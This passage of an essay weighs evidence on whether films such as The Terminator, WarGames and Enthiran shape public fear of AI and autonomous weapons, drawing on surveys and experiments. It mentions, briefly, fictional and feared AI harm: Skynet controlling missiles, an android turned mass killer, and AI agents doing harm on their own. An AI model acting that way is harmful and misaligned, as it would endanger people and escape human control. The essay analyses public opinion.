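People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. This doesn't show that the films caused their opposition, because Carpenter and Young could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched, and keen viewers may differ from others in many ways. Research on other technologies, including AI and gene editing, has often found that keen viewers are more favourable. A question about films is also a weaker reminder than watching one, so the experiment can't rule out effects that build up over years.

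Asking people how fiction has shaped their views has its own problems. In January 2023, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan questioned 510 people in India for a survey included in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). Of the respondents, 57% said that portrayals of weaponised AI in popular culture had influenced their views on regulating it. But when asked how, half said they didn't know, and another 15% gave unusable answers, some apparently written by AI. Bode and Mohan draw no firm conclusion, which seems right, since people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

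The survey also asked which kind of story had most influenced people's thinking. The most common answer, at 35%, was stories in which AI provides better weapons that can both attack and protect people. Stories of an uprising came second, at 25%. Several people named the Tamil film *Enthiran*, or *Robot* (2010), in which a scientist builds an android called Chitti for the Indian army. Chitti becomes a mass killer after a rival scientist installs a red chip in it, so a malicious person is partly to blame. Indians who know such plots don't necessarily oppose the weapons. In a 2020 poll by the research company Ipsos, India was the only country surveyed where a majority, 56%, supported them.

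Bode and colleagues asked the same questions of about 500 people each in France, Japan and the United States. Stories about better weapons also came first in all three countries. In Japan, 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, and stories about machine uprisings had little influence. If the fear came straight from Hollywood, it would presumably vary less between countries.

In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not lower people's trust in politics, though many had assumed they would. The experiments concerned dystopian fiction in general, so they are weak evidence about the effect of stories about Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films.

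A film's effect on one viewer can also matter more than its effect on the average viewer. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David and asked his top general whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The directive dealt with hackers but did not address the more serious mistake in the film, the decision to let a computer control missiles.

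### What Americans fear in 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll does not show that films caused this concern. News is at least as plausible a cause, since the poll followed widely reported warnings about out-of-control AI agents.

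The timing also counts against films as the main explanation. Skynet has been famous for decades, but American opinion has changed a great deal in the past five years. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares surveys by several organisations. In 2021, about twice as many people told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI as said the reverse. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one (52% against 9%). Films that were already famous can't easily explain this change, though they may affect how people interpret new events.

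The 73% also depends on the question's cautious wording, that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who thinks the chance is small can reasonably be concerned about that. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

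The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. People chose humans by 52% to 33%. If their fears had come mainly from the *Terminator* films, they would probably have chosen AI agents.

### Does the Terminator point people in the wrong direction?

Many researchers complain that fiction misleads people about the dangers of machines. News editors have used pictures of the Terminator to illustrate fairly minor advances in AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, has said that such films don't fit how people build AI. Someone who expects a machine with glowing red eyes may not worry about a worn pin, an unread email or a backup on the wrong disk. The "berserker" story about Lohatla is a good example. The films can also make the people who bought and connected the machine seem less responsible than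 they were.

A stronger version of the complaint is that fear of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about benefits. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

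This is good evidence that most people can worry about two things at once. It is weaker evidence about films, since the participants read headlines, and it doesn't cover institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talk of catastrophe might still affect which research gets funded or what regulators choose to examine. Regulators have a limited number of inspectors, and time spent on one problem is not available for another, even if the inspectors care about both.

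*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out what critics would have to show if they argue that talk of catastrophe attracts investment in AI, and that this draws attention away from its harms. They would need evidence that the talk caused the investment, when the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They would also need evidence that more investment leads people to neglect present harms, when it might just as well lead them to examine those harms more closely.

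Defenders of the stories reply that people need to think about some dangers before they happen, and that a plot makes this easier. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) asked people what could go wrong with medical AI and sorted their answers into 17 kinds of harm. Three kinds made up 79% of the answers from people who had no story. People who read a story named a wider range, and those who also discussed it named the widest.

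The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more kinds of harm. It rose from 2.3 without a story to 2.9 with one, and to 3.7 with a discussion as well. Answers split equally among 5, 8 and 13 kinds would give about the same values. A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, because some of the extra harms may be very unlikely. The stories were about realistic medical products, and discussing them helped more than reading alone, so a blockbuster that people watch for fun may do much less.

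The complaint and the defence can both be right about the same film, depending on what people take from it. In Scientific American, Hunt asks whether the world is heading for the future in *The Terminator* and answers, "Well, yes, it's happening now", citing drones in Ukraine and targeting software in Gaza. Neither has much in common with Skynet, and the comparison makes it harder to see who is responsible for them. But Hunt also calls for laws to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, which is a sensible lesson from a story in which people first try to switch the system off after giving it control of the missiles.
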